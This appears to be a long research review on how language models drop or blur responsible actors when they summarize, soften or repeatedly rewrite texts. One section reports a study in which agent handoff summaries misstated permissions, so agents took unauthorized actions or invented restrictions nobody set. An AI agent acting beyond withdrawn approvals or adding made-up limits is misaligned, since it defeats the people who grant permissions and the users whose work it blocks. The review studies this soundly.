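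The paper's other main evidence is its claim that the penalty accounts for about 82 percent of the negative influence on emotional words. But the table behind this figure shows that 82 percent of the penalty's own influence is negative, compared with 58 percent of the reward's. These percentages are calculated separately for each part of the training objective, so they don't show which part has more negative influence. If the reward had ten times as much influence overall, it would suppress about seven times as much emotion as the penalty.

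One result supports the penalty as a cause. When Krasitskii and colleagues relaxed it for emotional words only, the variance rose from 0.121 to between 0.158 and 0.167. They also found flattening under direct preference optimization, a method that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model, so the reward model is probably not the only cause. But this method still ties the trained model to a reference, so the finding can't separate out the penalty's effect either.

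Studies of editing give a different picture of emotion altogether.

| Study | Task | Change in emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Krasitskii and colleagues | Summarize posts and news | Less variation in sentiment |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Revise student essays | Positive words up 37–54%, negative words up 24–38% |
| *Voice Under Revision* | Improve personal stories | Emotion words up 14% |
| Huber and Niklaus | Improve arguments | English texts more negative, German texts more positive |

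Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks, since a summary has less room for emotional language than a revised essay. Some comes from the measures, since a text can gain both positive and negative words without its overall sentiment changing much. But results differ even for essays from the same collection. Abdulhai and colleagues thought the models made the essays on self-driving cars more optimistic, while Huber and Niklaus, using other models and prompts, found a more negative tone. There is no good basis for saying that models generally make the texts they edit less emotional.

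The evidence for a shift towards neutrality is somewhat better for a text's stance than for its emotion. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent (not percentage points) higher than in the group without a model. The other 28, who used it lightly or not at all for the writing itself, produced essays much like those written without a model.

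Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose whether to rely on it. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, and their essays would have been more neutral anyway. The result also concerns opinions about money, and a writer can decline to take a side on that question without removing anyone from an account of events.

Emotion and agency can vary independently, as four versions of the same fact show:

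| | Names the actor | Leaves the actor out |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | "Helen Marsh recklessly ordered the crew to keep a dangerous furnace running." | "It is a disgrace that a dangerous furnace was kept running." |
| Calm | "Helen Marsh ordered the crew to keep the furnace running." | "The furnace was kept running." |

A sentiment score can distinguish the angry row from the calm one, but it doesn't show whether Marsh is mentioned. A model could therefore make a text more emotional and still remove her, or make it calmer and keep her.

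### Softening a complaint

None of the four studies in the comparison of emotion asked a model to soften a complaint, a grievance or an incident report, and none counted the actors in what their models wrote. These are the texts in which softening could do the most damage, because their purpose is often to say who did what. Suppose one of the furnace crew drafts this complaint:

> On 3 March Helen Marsh ordered us to keep Furnace 2 running with the alarm going. Cole switched the alarm off. When I objected, Marsh told me to shut up or go home.

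Asked to make it more professional, a model could write:

> On 3 March Helen Marsh instructed us to keep Furnace 2 running although the alarm was sounding, and Mr Cole then silenced it. When I objected, Ms Marsh told me to stop talking or leave.

Or it could write:

> I would like to raise a concern about the continued operation of Furnace 2 on 3 March during an alarm. I felt that my objections were not fully heard.

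Both versions are invented, and both are polite enough to send. The first names the actor for all three acts, so its actor recall is 3/3. The second scores 0/3. It turns Marsh's order into "continued operation" and omits Cole's act.

The last act changed in a way specific to this kind of rewriting. In the first version, Marsh told a worker to shut up, which witnesses could confirm or deny, but in the second the worker felt unheard. The complaint now describes how the worker felt and mentions no one else. The company can say it is sorry the worker felt that way without finding out what Marsh said.

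The models' preference for nouns and the tilt towards leniency in ReTold-2k's neutral-observer stories give some reason to expect the second kind of rewrite, but neither measures softening. To measure it, researchers could give models the same complaints with three requests (correct the spelling, shorten the text, make it professional) and count the actors in each result. They would need to keep the shortened and professional versions the same length, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether the professional version lost Marsh because of its tone or because it was shorter.

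## Does the loss depend on who the actor is?

The loss may depend on who the actor is, but nobody has yet shown this for people responsible for harm. The cleanest experiments change only a name in an article and compare the summaries. In one, older summarization programs mentioned Donald Trump less often than other politicians whose names replaced his in the same articles. In another, exchanging men's and women's names made almost no difference to who appeared in the summary. Neither experiment measured whether the summaries still identified who had done what. Other studies deal with violence or politics more directly, but their models answered questions, played roles or labeled events instead of summarizing a text.

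### Even and selective losses

Suppose two models summarize the same accident reports, which attribute half of the harmful acts to managers and half to workers. The table gives each model's actor recall.

| | Managers' acts | Workers' acts | All acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 30% | 90% | 60% |

Both models lose the same number of actors. Model A's summaries include too little about who caused the accidents, but what they include isn't slanted. Model B's summaries attribute three quarters of the acts that have a named actor to workers, although the original reports blamed both groups equally. Longer summaries might fix Model A's problem but leave Model B's slant in place.

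Separate figures for each group show the imbalance but not its cause. Managers like Peter Lund often act months before an accident, so Model B may leave them out because it cuts background, not because they are managers. A swap test can separate such causes. A researcher could make two copies of the furnace report that differ only in whether Tarn Steel is American or Chinese. If summaries of one copy name Lund more often, the company's nationality must be the reason.

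Models can word a summary differently each time, so one pair of summaries is weak evidence. If Lund appears in 7 of 10 summaries of one copy and 4 of 10 of the other, the difference could easily be luck. If the counts are 70 and 40 out of 100, the difference is almost certainly not luck. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses a related method to look for omissions. It changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed and measures how much less probable the summary becomes.

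### Exchanging Biden and Trump

For *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) collected 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced each man's name with the other's, or with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's, and had four programs summarize the original and altered articles. One program copied whole sentences from the article, and the other three wrote their own.

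All three programs that wrote their own sentences named the politician more often when another politician's name replaced Trump's in the article. They were also less likely to use the word "administration" when the article was about Trump. Most of the programs linked Biden with the title "Vice President" even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The summaries of an article's two versions differed most when the article focused heavily on the politician.

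The result for "administration" is the closest to actor demotion. "The Biden administration cancelled the permit" attributes the decision to an institution, while "Trump cancelled the permit" attributes it to one man. The programs may therefore have mentioned Trump less but presented him more as acting alone. Leaving his name out would shield him in a story about a scandal but deny him credit in a story about a success, so whether it hurt him depends on the article. Zhou and Tan reject the interpretation that the summaries were "anti-Trump".

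They report the direction and statistical significance of each difference but not its size, and with this many articles even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The differences may also simply reflect the age of the training data. The three programs that wrote their own sentences had learned to summarize from news published between 2007 and 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that period, and Trump had never held office. Swapping famous names can also produce strange articles, such as one in which Bush campaigns for president in 2020. All four programs are older than today's chatbots, so the experiment is now more useful as an example of how to test for this than as evidence about current systems.

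### When the slant is already in the source

Without a swap, a biased source can make a fair summarizer look biased. Steen and Markert (2024) demonstrated this in *Bias in News Summarization* with four artificial summarizers they had designed to behave in known ways. They ran the summarizers on 11,490 news articles and scored the balance of male and female words in the summaries against a reference, with 0 meaning no bias. The first column of scores uses an equal split as the reference, and the second uses the balance in the articles.

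| How the artificial summarizer chose sentences | Compared with an equal split | Compared with the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| The first three | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| More from sports articles, fewer from family articles | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| The most male words in sports articles, the most female words in family articles | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last summarizer was designed to be sexist, but it looks the least biased in the first column. Men already dominated the articles, and the summarizer over-represented women in family stories and men in sports stories, which offset each other. Adjusting for the imbalance in the articles helps, but the summarizer that only favours sport still looks more biased than the sexist one.

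The same mistake is easy to make with responsible actors. American television news is already more likely to obscure who fired when police kill someone than when civilians do. Suppose that 60 of 100 articles about shootings by police identify the shooter, as do 90 of 100 articles about shootings by civilians. A summarizer that keeps 90 percent of the identifications in each group will identify 54 officers and 81 civilians. Someone who counted only the summaries would see a 27-point gap and might accuse the summarizer of protecting the police, although its actor recall is the same for both groups.

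*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 summarization models and found that their summaries often contained more framing (selective emphasis and omission) than summaries written by people. The rate of framing varied widely by topic, but the study didn't swap one actor for another in the same text, so this variation can't show whether the models treated different actors differently.

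Steen and Markert rewrote 683 newswire articles 20 times each to remove the gender slant in the source, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that half the people in each version were men and half were women. They tested two older summarizers and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. The odds that a summary would mention a person differed by at most 4 percent between men and women, which is like the difference between a 50 percent and a 51 percent chance.

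Gender had a clearer effect on what the models invented. When the appointee in an article was called Melissa Levin instead of Roger Levin, one summary described her as the exchange's "first female executive", which the article did not say. A model can therefore mention different groups at equal rates and still treat them unequally in the details it adds. These articles covered ordinary news, so the test doesn't show whether a model would treat men and women accused of harm equally.

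### Soldiers and rebels in West Africa

Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, compared how models treat state forces and other armed groups. They gave six small models descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and asked them to assign each event one of six labels, such as "battle", "protest" or "violence against civilians". The correct labels came from ACLED, a project whose human coders record political violence. Muki and Owolabi had trained two of the models on ACLED's African data.

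In Nigeria, every model applied the label "violence against civilians" less often to events involving state forces than to other events, by 18 to 36 percentage points. Most of this gap probably reflects the events themselves, though Muki and Owolabi interpret it as a bias in favour of the state. Their two specially trained models agreed with ACLED on 97 percent of the Nigerian events and still had gaps of 31 and 32 points. The sample of 1,000 events was half state and half non-state, so an error rate of 3 percent could create a gap of at most 6 points. At least 25 points must therefore come from ACLED's own labels.

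A fairer comparison includes only events that ACLED classifies as violence against civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B recognized these events 22.5 points less often when state forces were involved, and OLMo 2 7B 12.5 points less often, while Llama 3.2 3B showed no difference. In Cameroon, OLMo recognized state violence 8.9 points more often. The models had no shared tendency to overlook state violence, though some were much worse at recognizing it in one country.

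Muki and Owolabi also swapped actors, for example by changing "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group". In Cameroon, the swaps changed the label in 0 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the model, which was not significantly different from the effect of harmless edits. The swaps had no significant effect in Nigeria either. However, the Cameroon test used only about 45 swaps per model, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

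Loaded wording had a clearer effect. In Nigeria, adding "using excessive force" changed 19.3 percent of the labels, compared with 4.4 percent for harmless edits. The highest rate in the paper, 66.7 percent for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, is based on only six cases. These results are for labels rather than summaries, and a model can label an event "violence against civilians" without saying who committed it. But if reports routinely condemn one side's attacks and describe the other's in neutral terms, a model this sensitive to wording could treat the sides differently even if their names had no effect.

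### Covert political bias

A model can also favour one side through grammar. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, uses the term "covert political bias" for unequal treatment of comparable left-wing and right-wing topics by a model that states no opinion. The paper lists 38 techniques that can produce this bias, including passives that hide the agent and nominalizations such as "The destruction occurred" for "The army destroyed it". Either construction counts as bias only if the model uses it more often for one side than the other.

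The test has 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Researchers asked each model to argue separately that each topic was good, bad, right and wrong, with five phrasings of each request, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model. GPT-5.5 read each pair and rated how unequally the model treated the two topics. Seven leading models scored between 25 and 47 percent for consistency, where higher is better.

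These scores don't show how often the models hid an actor. The judge gives one rating for all 38 techniques, so a model could score badly for sarcasm, selective evidence or moralizing while naming every actor. The pairs also aren't true swaps, because Obama and Reagan did different things and accurate answers about them would differ.

The paper's opening example shows how hard it can be to judge agency. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, and instead criticized "extremist Islamist movements", among other things. The researchers label this as shifting blame away from Islam. The model plainly treated the two religions unequally, but "extremist Islamist movements" does name an actor, only a narrower one than the whole religion. People disagree politically about whether that is evasive or precise, and counting missing agents can't resolve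 the disagreement.

Phan and colleagues cite a study by Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas that comes closer to swapping the actor. Models in that study were more likely to classify a hypothetical incident as terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when they were Christian or left-wing. The finding is about how models label an act, not whether they name the perpetrator.

To reduce covert bias, Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with rewards for consistency and helpfulness. For some prompts, another model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and a judge placed Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward at 3. This reward was multiplied by a helpfulness reward, because a model could otherwise be rated as balanced by saying nothing. On other prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. After about 1,000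 prompts, Qwen's consistency score had risen from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent.

This training addresses loss that depends on who the actor is, but not loss that is the same for every actor. A model that wrote "mistakes were made" about every politician would still be consistent. The helpfulness reward discourages empty answers, but an answer can be detailed and direct without saying who made a decision. Phan and colleagues don't report whether the training affected how often passives hide the agent.

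### Officers, survivors and passives

A model may also change how often it uses the passive depending on whose voice it imitates. Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, asked GPT-4o to describe 197 historical events, each in the voice of someone directly affected and in the voice of someone more distant. The ratio of passive to active subjects was on average 0.025 higher for the directly affected speakers, a small difference (0.18 standard deviations). The difference was 0.049 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.070 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

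Lamia and colleagues conclude that directly affected speakers use more passives in institutional settings and more active verbs when describing personal trauma. They base this on the ten events with the largest differences, divided among five topics. The average difference for cultural events, 0.61, is almost the same as the largest single difference in the whole set, so it probably comes from one event.

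One example from Lamia and colleagues fits the idea well. When the model played a North Korean officer, it wrote that a missile test "was carried out with precision", but when it played a UN diplomat, it wrote that the test "violates international resolutions". However, the study defined the directly affected group as anyone who was present, suffered harm or had operational control. The group's average therefore combines victims with the people responsible, so it can't show whether models help conceal the people responsible.

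In the mining disaster used as a contrast, the active sentences don't name anyone responsible either. The survivor says "The earth swallowed them", and the government official says that the mining sector "has endangered lives for years". GPT-4o had no source text for any of these events, so there was no named actor in a source for it to drop.

### Models from different countries

Nobody seems to have tested whether Chinese, American or European models drop different officials when they summarize the same politically sensitive text. The closest studies test what models will and won't say.

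*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and a mostly Western group of models answered 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers stood out from the others, but not when Amazon's cloud service hosted the model. On sensitive American subjects, neither version stood out. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that judges labeled only 1 of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 English answers as Chinese propaganda, compared with 29 in Traditional Chinese. For OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the counts were 2 and 19. A model's country of origin is too crude a category, because the same model can behave differently depending on the language and the company running it.

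*InfoOps Bench* (2026) includes 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, among them that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance was less than 10 points lower with these claims than with harmless ones. The test measures refusals, which users can see. A summary that said only "the protests were violently suppressed" would count as compliance, and a reader might never notice that it omitted the military.

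*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) comes closer to this problem because its concept of soft censorship includes leaving crimes and human rights out of descriptions of political figures. But a model describing a politician from memory may omit a crime because it never learned about it. That explanation doesn't apply when a model summarizes an article that states the crime.

### The "humanitarian passive"

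In *Suffering Without Perpetrators*, Startari (2026) gives the most detailed argument that models conceal certain actors. Startari argues that AI-written accounts of conflict tend to describe civilian suffering while weakening its link to whoever caused it, and calls this pattern the humanitarian passive. The name is misleading because the pattern also includes nominalizations, vague causes such as "amid tensions" and active sentences such as "Iran struggled with medicine shortages".

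Palestine is the main case. Startari describes how "Israeli forces struck the area, killing civilians" could become "Civilians were killed", and then "Civilian suffering and infrastructure damage worsened amid the crisis". In the case of Iran, as with Lund's refusals, the decisions are several steps away from the harm. Human Rights Watch and UN experts have linked Iranian patients' difficulty getting medicine to American sanctions and banks' excessive caution in applying them. "Patients faced shortages" omits the government that imposed the sanctions and the banks that blocked payments.

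Startari proposes to measure such losses with a Responsibility Loss Index, which runs from 0 to 4:

| Score | What has happened to the actor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The actor, act, victim and consequence all remain |
| 1 | The actor remains but is slightly in the background |
| 2 | The actor remains but no longer performs the act grammatically |
| 3 | The text keeps the harm and omits the actor |
| 4 | The text also turns the act into a noun or a general condition, such as a crisis |

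The paper reports no scores for real model outputs. Startari wrote the example sentences to illustrate the theory, and describes a collection of texts and summaries that researchers could assemble, with suggested sizes from 120 to 300 pairs. Startari predicts that cautious or diplomatic prompts will hide more actors, but calls this "a hypothesis, not a conclusion". The title of Startari's popular article, *AI Says Palestinians Are Dying, But Not Who Is Killing Them*, states the hypothesis as fact.

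The index would need some changes before anyone could use it to test the hypothesis. Startari rates "Civilians were killed and residential buildings were damaged in the strike" as a medium loss, but the sentence omits the attacker, so it should score 3, which the scale defines as high. Elsewhere, Startari defines the index as a combination of several rates, including those of passives and nominalizations, but gives no weights for combining them. The index also has no score for a summary that omits the strike. The prompt meant to produce a neutral summary includes an instruction to preserve every responsible actor, so the results can't show what models do by default.

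Startari applies the standard to everyone, so removing a Palestinian armed group from an account of its attack would also count. The plan includes other cases, such as Ukraine and Sudan. But even a high average score for Palestine would show only that models omit actors from texts about Palestine. To show that models protect one side, researchers would need similar accounts in which the two sides' roles are reversed.

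### Unequal sources, disputed facts and fame

If researchers found that summaries of reports from Gaza left out the attacker twice as often as summaries of reports from Ukraine, the gap might come from differences in the reports themselves. A summarizer with no preference between the sides would produce the same gap if the reports from Gaza named the attacker later or less often. Comparing each summary with its source would correct for reports that never named the attacker, but not for reports that named the attacker late.

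The facts might also be more disputed in one set of reports than in another. A model might keep the actor when it summarizes "Israeli forces struck the hospital" but shorten "Gaza officials blamed Israel for the strike, which Israel denied" to "a strike hit the hospital". A fair test would have to match the reports on the certainty of the accusation, the number of sources and any denial.

Fame could either reduce or increase the loss. A summary can identify Trump in one word, while "Peter Lund, operations director of Tarn Steel" takes seven, so a tight length limit favours naming famous people. But a model also has more information about famous people, and those associations can affect its summary, as the repeated use of "Vice President" for Biden suggests. ReTold-2k's stories lightened the perpetrator's responsibility more often than they increased it, but this doesn't show whether fame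 matters, because it doesn't compare different kinds of perpetrator.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would use reports of a market being shelled, with identical evidence and word order, and change only which of two invented countries did the shelling. Any consistent difference in how often summaries omitted each country would have to come from the invented names themselves, so it should be close to zero. The second experiment would put real countries into the same reports. If the summaries then omitted one country's army more often, neither the sources nor disputed facts could explain it. Researchers could check the influence of fame by adding countries that are equally well known but have no part in the conflict.

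## Do the losses add up when a text is rewritten again and again?

Losses can add up, because a name dropped in one rewrite will usually be missing from every later version. But they probably don't build up at a steady rate. In some experiments most of the damage came in the first few rewrites, while in others it continued for a hundred rewrites. No experiment on repeated rewriting seems to have tracked perpetrators or decision-makers from version to version, so the evidence about people like Peter Lund is indirect.

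### From incident report to search answer

Suppose an engineer at Tarn Steel writes a report on the furnace explosion. A manager has a model summarize it for the board, an assistant turns the summary into a briefing, and the press office rewrites the briefing for journalists. Months later, a chatbot uses the press text to answer a question about the explosion.

| Version | What it says about the decisions |
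|---|---|
| Incident report | "Peter Lund, operations director, twice refused to fund valve repairs. Helen Marsh, plant manager, ordered the crew to keep Furnace 2 running despite an alarm." |
| Management summary | "The operations director twice refused to fund valve repairs. Helen Marsh ordered the crew to keep Furnace 2 running despite an alarm." |
| Briefing | "Valve repairs had twice been refused. The plant manager kept Furnace 2 running despite an alarm." |
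| Press text | "Furnace 2 was kept running despite an alarm, and an unrepaired valve failed." |
| Search answer | "The furnace exploded after a valve failed." |

Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before, so someone who checked the steps one at a time might find little wrong. But the search answer leaves out both people and both decisions that were in the incident report.

The press office could remove Marsh from the briefing, but it couldn't put Lund back, because the briefing doesn't mention him. Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, describe this asymmetry with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If each version depends only on the one before it, then

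I(S₀; Sₙ) ≤ I(S₀; Sₙ₋₁)

Here S₀ is the original text, Sₙ is the text after n rewrites, and I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one text from the other. A rewrite can keep all the information the previous version had about the original, but it can't add any.

The rule no longer holds if a writer can consult the source or already knows the facts. A model that reads "the president" in a briefing from 2014 can supply Barack Obama's name. It probably can't supply the name of the person who ran operations at Tarn Steel, and if it looks up the current director, it may wrongly name Lund's successor. Long chains of rewrites should therefore lose the names of obscure people more often than those of famous people, though this is only an inference.

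A later version can also turn a missing name into a false statement. If the chatbot adds that nobody has been identified as responsible, that matches the press text but contradicts the incident report, which identifies someone.

### The survival arithmetic

In the simplest model, every actor has the same probability r of surviving each rewrite, regardless of what happened earlier, so the probability of surviving n rewrites is rⁿ. If each rewrite loses one in twenty of the remaining actors, r is 0.95, and about two in five are lost after ten rewrites, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

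| Chance of surviving one rewrite | After 4 rewrites | After 10 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |

The furnace chain has four rewrites. The values of r are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one.

Park and colleagues found a vanished actor in 1.4 percent of summaries, but r can't be calculated from that figure alone because it counts summaries, not actors. Treating 1.4 percent as the loss rate per actor would make r 0.986 and ten-step survival 87 percent. If every article instead had five actors and each affected summary lost only one of them, r would be 0.997 and ten-step survival 97 percent. Survival could be well below either figure if actors who disappeared along with their acts were also counted.

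No one could repeat that step ten times either, because the summaries were about 55 percent as long as the articles. At that rate, four rounds would cut 550 words to about 50, and ten would leave one or two.

### Is the risk the same at every step?

Some actors are easier to leave out of a summary than others. Suppose half the people in a report are central and never disappear, while the rest have a 90 percent chance of surviving each rewrite. The first rewrite keeps 95 percent of them on average, as in the simple model. After ten rewrites, 67 percent remain, compared with 60 percent in the simple model, because the people still in the text are increasingly the central ones. In the extreme case, only 5 percent are vulnerable, the first rewrite removes them all, and nobody disappears after that.

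Some evidence suggests that repeatedly rewritten texts settle into a stable pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The sentences soon began to alternate between two similar wordings, with each paraphrase resembling the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means identical, this resemblance averaged 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.81 for GPT-4o. Switching between models or prompts didn't stop this alternation, which also appeared when models repeatedly polished a text or made it more formal.

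In one example, the filibuster stops "51 senators from steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round the senators are "dominating the minority", in the eighth they are "overpowering" it, and in the ninth they are dominating it again, but no version drops them. Once the wording settles, further rewrites will probably keep the actors still in the text, but they won't restore any that were already lost.

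Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases each time, which may have made the wording more stable than it would be in ordinary use. The wording also can't stabilize this way in a chain like the one at Tarn Steel, because each version has a different purpose and most are shorter than the last.

The risk of loss can also rise suddenly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through an AI assistant's running summary of past sessions. In session 8, the brand appeared 40 percent of the way through the summary. By session 30, the summary had nearly quadrupled in length, and the brand appeared 93 percent of the way through. The summary then exceeded its word limit, its end was cut off, and the brand was gone by session 35. In session 50, the only remaining line about skincare concerned a niece. If the line about the brand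 had instead recorded who refused a repair, a reader could not have predicted its loss from how long it had survived.

The most direct test of a constant r used human writers. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) had crowd workers shorten 16 medical abstracts from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, then 500, 250, 125 and 64. Each worker saw only the previous summary. After several cuts, the remaining keyphrases were more likely to survive the next one, while the remaining facts were less likely to. Lund's name is like a keyphrase and his refusal of the repairs is a fact, so his name might outlast the statement of what he did.

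Other workers summarized the original abstracts directly to each length, which separates the damage caused by the chain from the damage caused by shortening. At the same length, summaries at the end of a chain gave the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries. Yet a good intermediate summary could improve later ones by removing clutter. A management summary that opened with Lund's refusals might therefore protect him better than a direct summary of a long report.

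### A hundred rounds of translation and rephrasing

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested much longer chains in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models translate short news articles, book summaries and film scripts from English into another language and back, 100 times. Most chains used Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, and some added Gemma 2 9B.

One news item began with a lorry driver who had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. After the model had translated the item into Thai and back ten times, a bus had replaced the driver as the one fined, and a rock had come loose from it. By the fiftieth round trip, the bus had become the injured party, hit by the rock and given compensation. By the hundredth, the compensation had gone to a small car.

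To measure factuality, another model split each output into single facts and checked them against the original. The score fell four to six times as steeply for news articles that went through Thai as for those that went through French. In chains that combined several languages and models, it fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 (out of 1) after ten rounds and to 0.04 after a hundred. Nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds. If the score had kept falling at that rate, it would have been practically zero after a hundred.

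In rephrasing chains based on 30 news articles, factuality declined more gradually and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds, even though the models had instructions to preserve the full meaning. Chains that mixed all three models did worst. The gradual decline is evidence that the easy losses don't all happen at the first step.

Randomness may partly explain why these results differ from the stable paraphrases of Wang and colleagues. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. With the temperature near zero, Llama's translations through French became slightly less factual in the first two rounds and then stabilized, but at a temperature of 1 they kept getting worse. A prompt that forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail also reduced the decline.

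None of these scores measures actor recall, since a true sentence that omits the driver does not lower the score. Actors could therefore disappear faster or more slowly than factuality declines. The models are also far weaker than current ones, especially in Thai.

### Drift in tone and certainty

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for stable end states, which they call attractors. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

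To locate an attractor, they fitted a line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value in the original text:

final value = a + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings the property closer to a/(1 − s), whatever its initial value. For example, if a = 0.04 and s = 0.2 for toxicity, a very rude text that scores 0.90 would score 0.22 after one chain and 0.08 after two, and further repeats would bring it closer to 0.05.

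Toxicity fell quickly towards zero and had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Positivity changed little when the models only rephrased. Drift was generally stronger when the instruction gave the models more freedom. Similarly, the models in ReTold-2k lost more actors in stories than in summaries.

A complaint that calls Marsh a reckless idiot would probably lose the insult within a few steps, though not necessarily her name. Perez and colleagues also found that results after the first step can be a poor predictor of later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Similarly, a model that names more actors than other models in one summary might name fewer at the end of a chain.

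Repeated paraphrasing can make claims sound increasingly certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports and scientific papers up to five times in a row, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. In the radiology sentences, overstatement increased with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Understatement stayed flat, below 15 percent for four of the five models. In the scientific sentences, most of the change in both directions came with the first paraphrase.

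Even the overstatement grew more slowly than the simple model would predict. If each paraphrase had independently overstated a fifth of the sentences that were still unchanged, and none had recovered, 67 percent would have been overstated after five paraphrases. A later rewrite can also restore a lost "may" without any information about the case, but it needs that information to restore a name.

Belem and colleagues point out that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, so there were more to lose. Accident reports also contain many, such as "Lund appears to have refused the repairs". Repeated rewriting could turn this into a plain accusation, making readers too sure of Lund's guilt. It could also remove his name and leave only "repairs were refused", so that readers never learn of his possible role.

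Low temperature helped in the translation chains, but here removing the randomness made a single rewrite distort certainty more, mostly through overstatement. A setting that keeps the facts stable may therefore still make them sound more certain.

### When an agent has only the summary

AI agents on long tasks often run out of space for their history. A common solution is to have the agent write a handoff summary, delete most of the history and continue from the summary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested whether such summaries misstate what an agent is allowed or required to do. The agents were small open models working on artificial office and coding tasks, and every permission was recorded separately.

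In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval. The agent wrote in its summary that he "approved but added a condition" about a maintenance window. The summary names the right decision-maker but omits his withdrawal. When Chu ran the next stage from this summary, the agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. It never did so after Chu replaced the sentence with neutral filler.

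False permissions were rare. In one set of new tasks, two AI readers confirmed them in 0.1 percent of one model's summaries and 1.3 percent of the other's. These are probably underestimates, since the readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Chu traced 42 cases from several sets of tasks. In 18, someone had withdrawn an approval. In 21, a person with no authority to approve had made a remark such as "cron tweaks don't need approval", and the summary in effect presented that person as the decision-maker.

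Across two sets of tests, agents that received a false permission took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs. The number fell to 7 when filler replaced the false sentences and to 0 when the agents had the full history. In a later set, the filler made less difference. The count fell from 17 to 11 of 48, and that drop could be due to chance.

Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2 and 2.4 percent of summaries, but removing them had no reliable effect on new tasks. Many seem to have come from a vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one saying that only the rules or the user's request could require approval, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new tasks.

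Chu studied single handoffs, so the results don't show whether such errors accumulate. But an agent that has only the summary can't find out that Mehta changed his mind, and neither can any agent that works from its notes.

### When copies look like confirmation

News articles also pass from one outlet to another, and readers may mistake the copies for separate sources. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9 percent of them. In a labeled sample, most of the near-copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed content.

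They then gave models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often three of the models accepted them.

| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, labeled as rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 36% |

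Identical copies did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly more likely to accept a claim than one report did, but it accepted every claim when the wording varied. Rewriting a copy can therefore make it more persuasive as well as harder to recognize. Metales and colleagues had three models produce 600 rewrites. The program that found the near-copies linked none of these to their originals, although it linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints.

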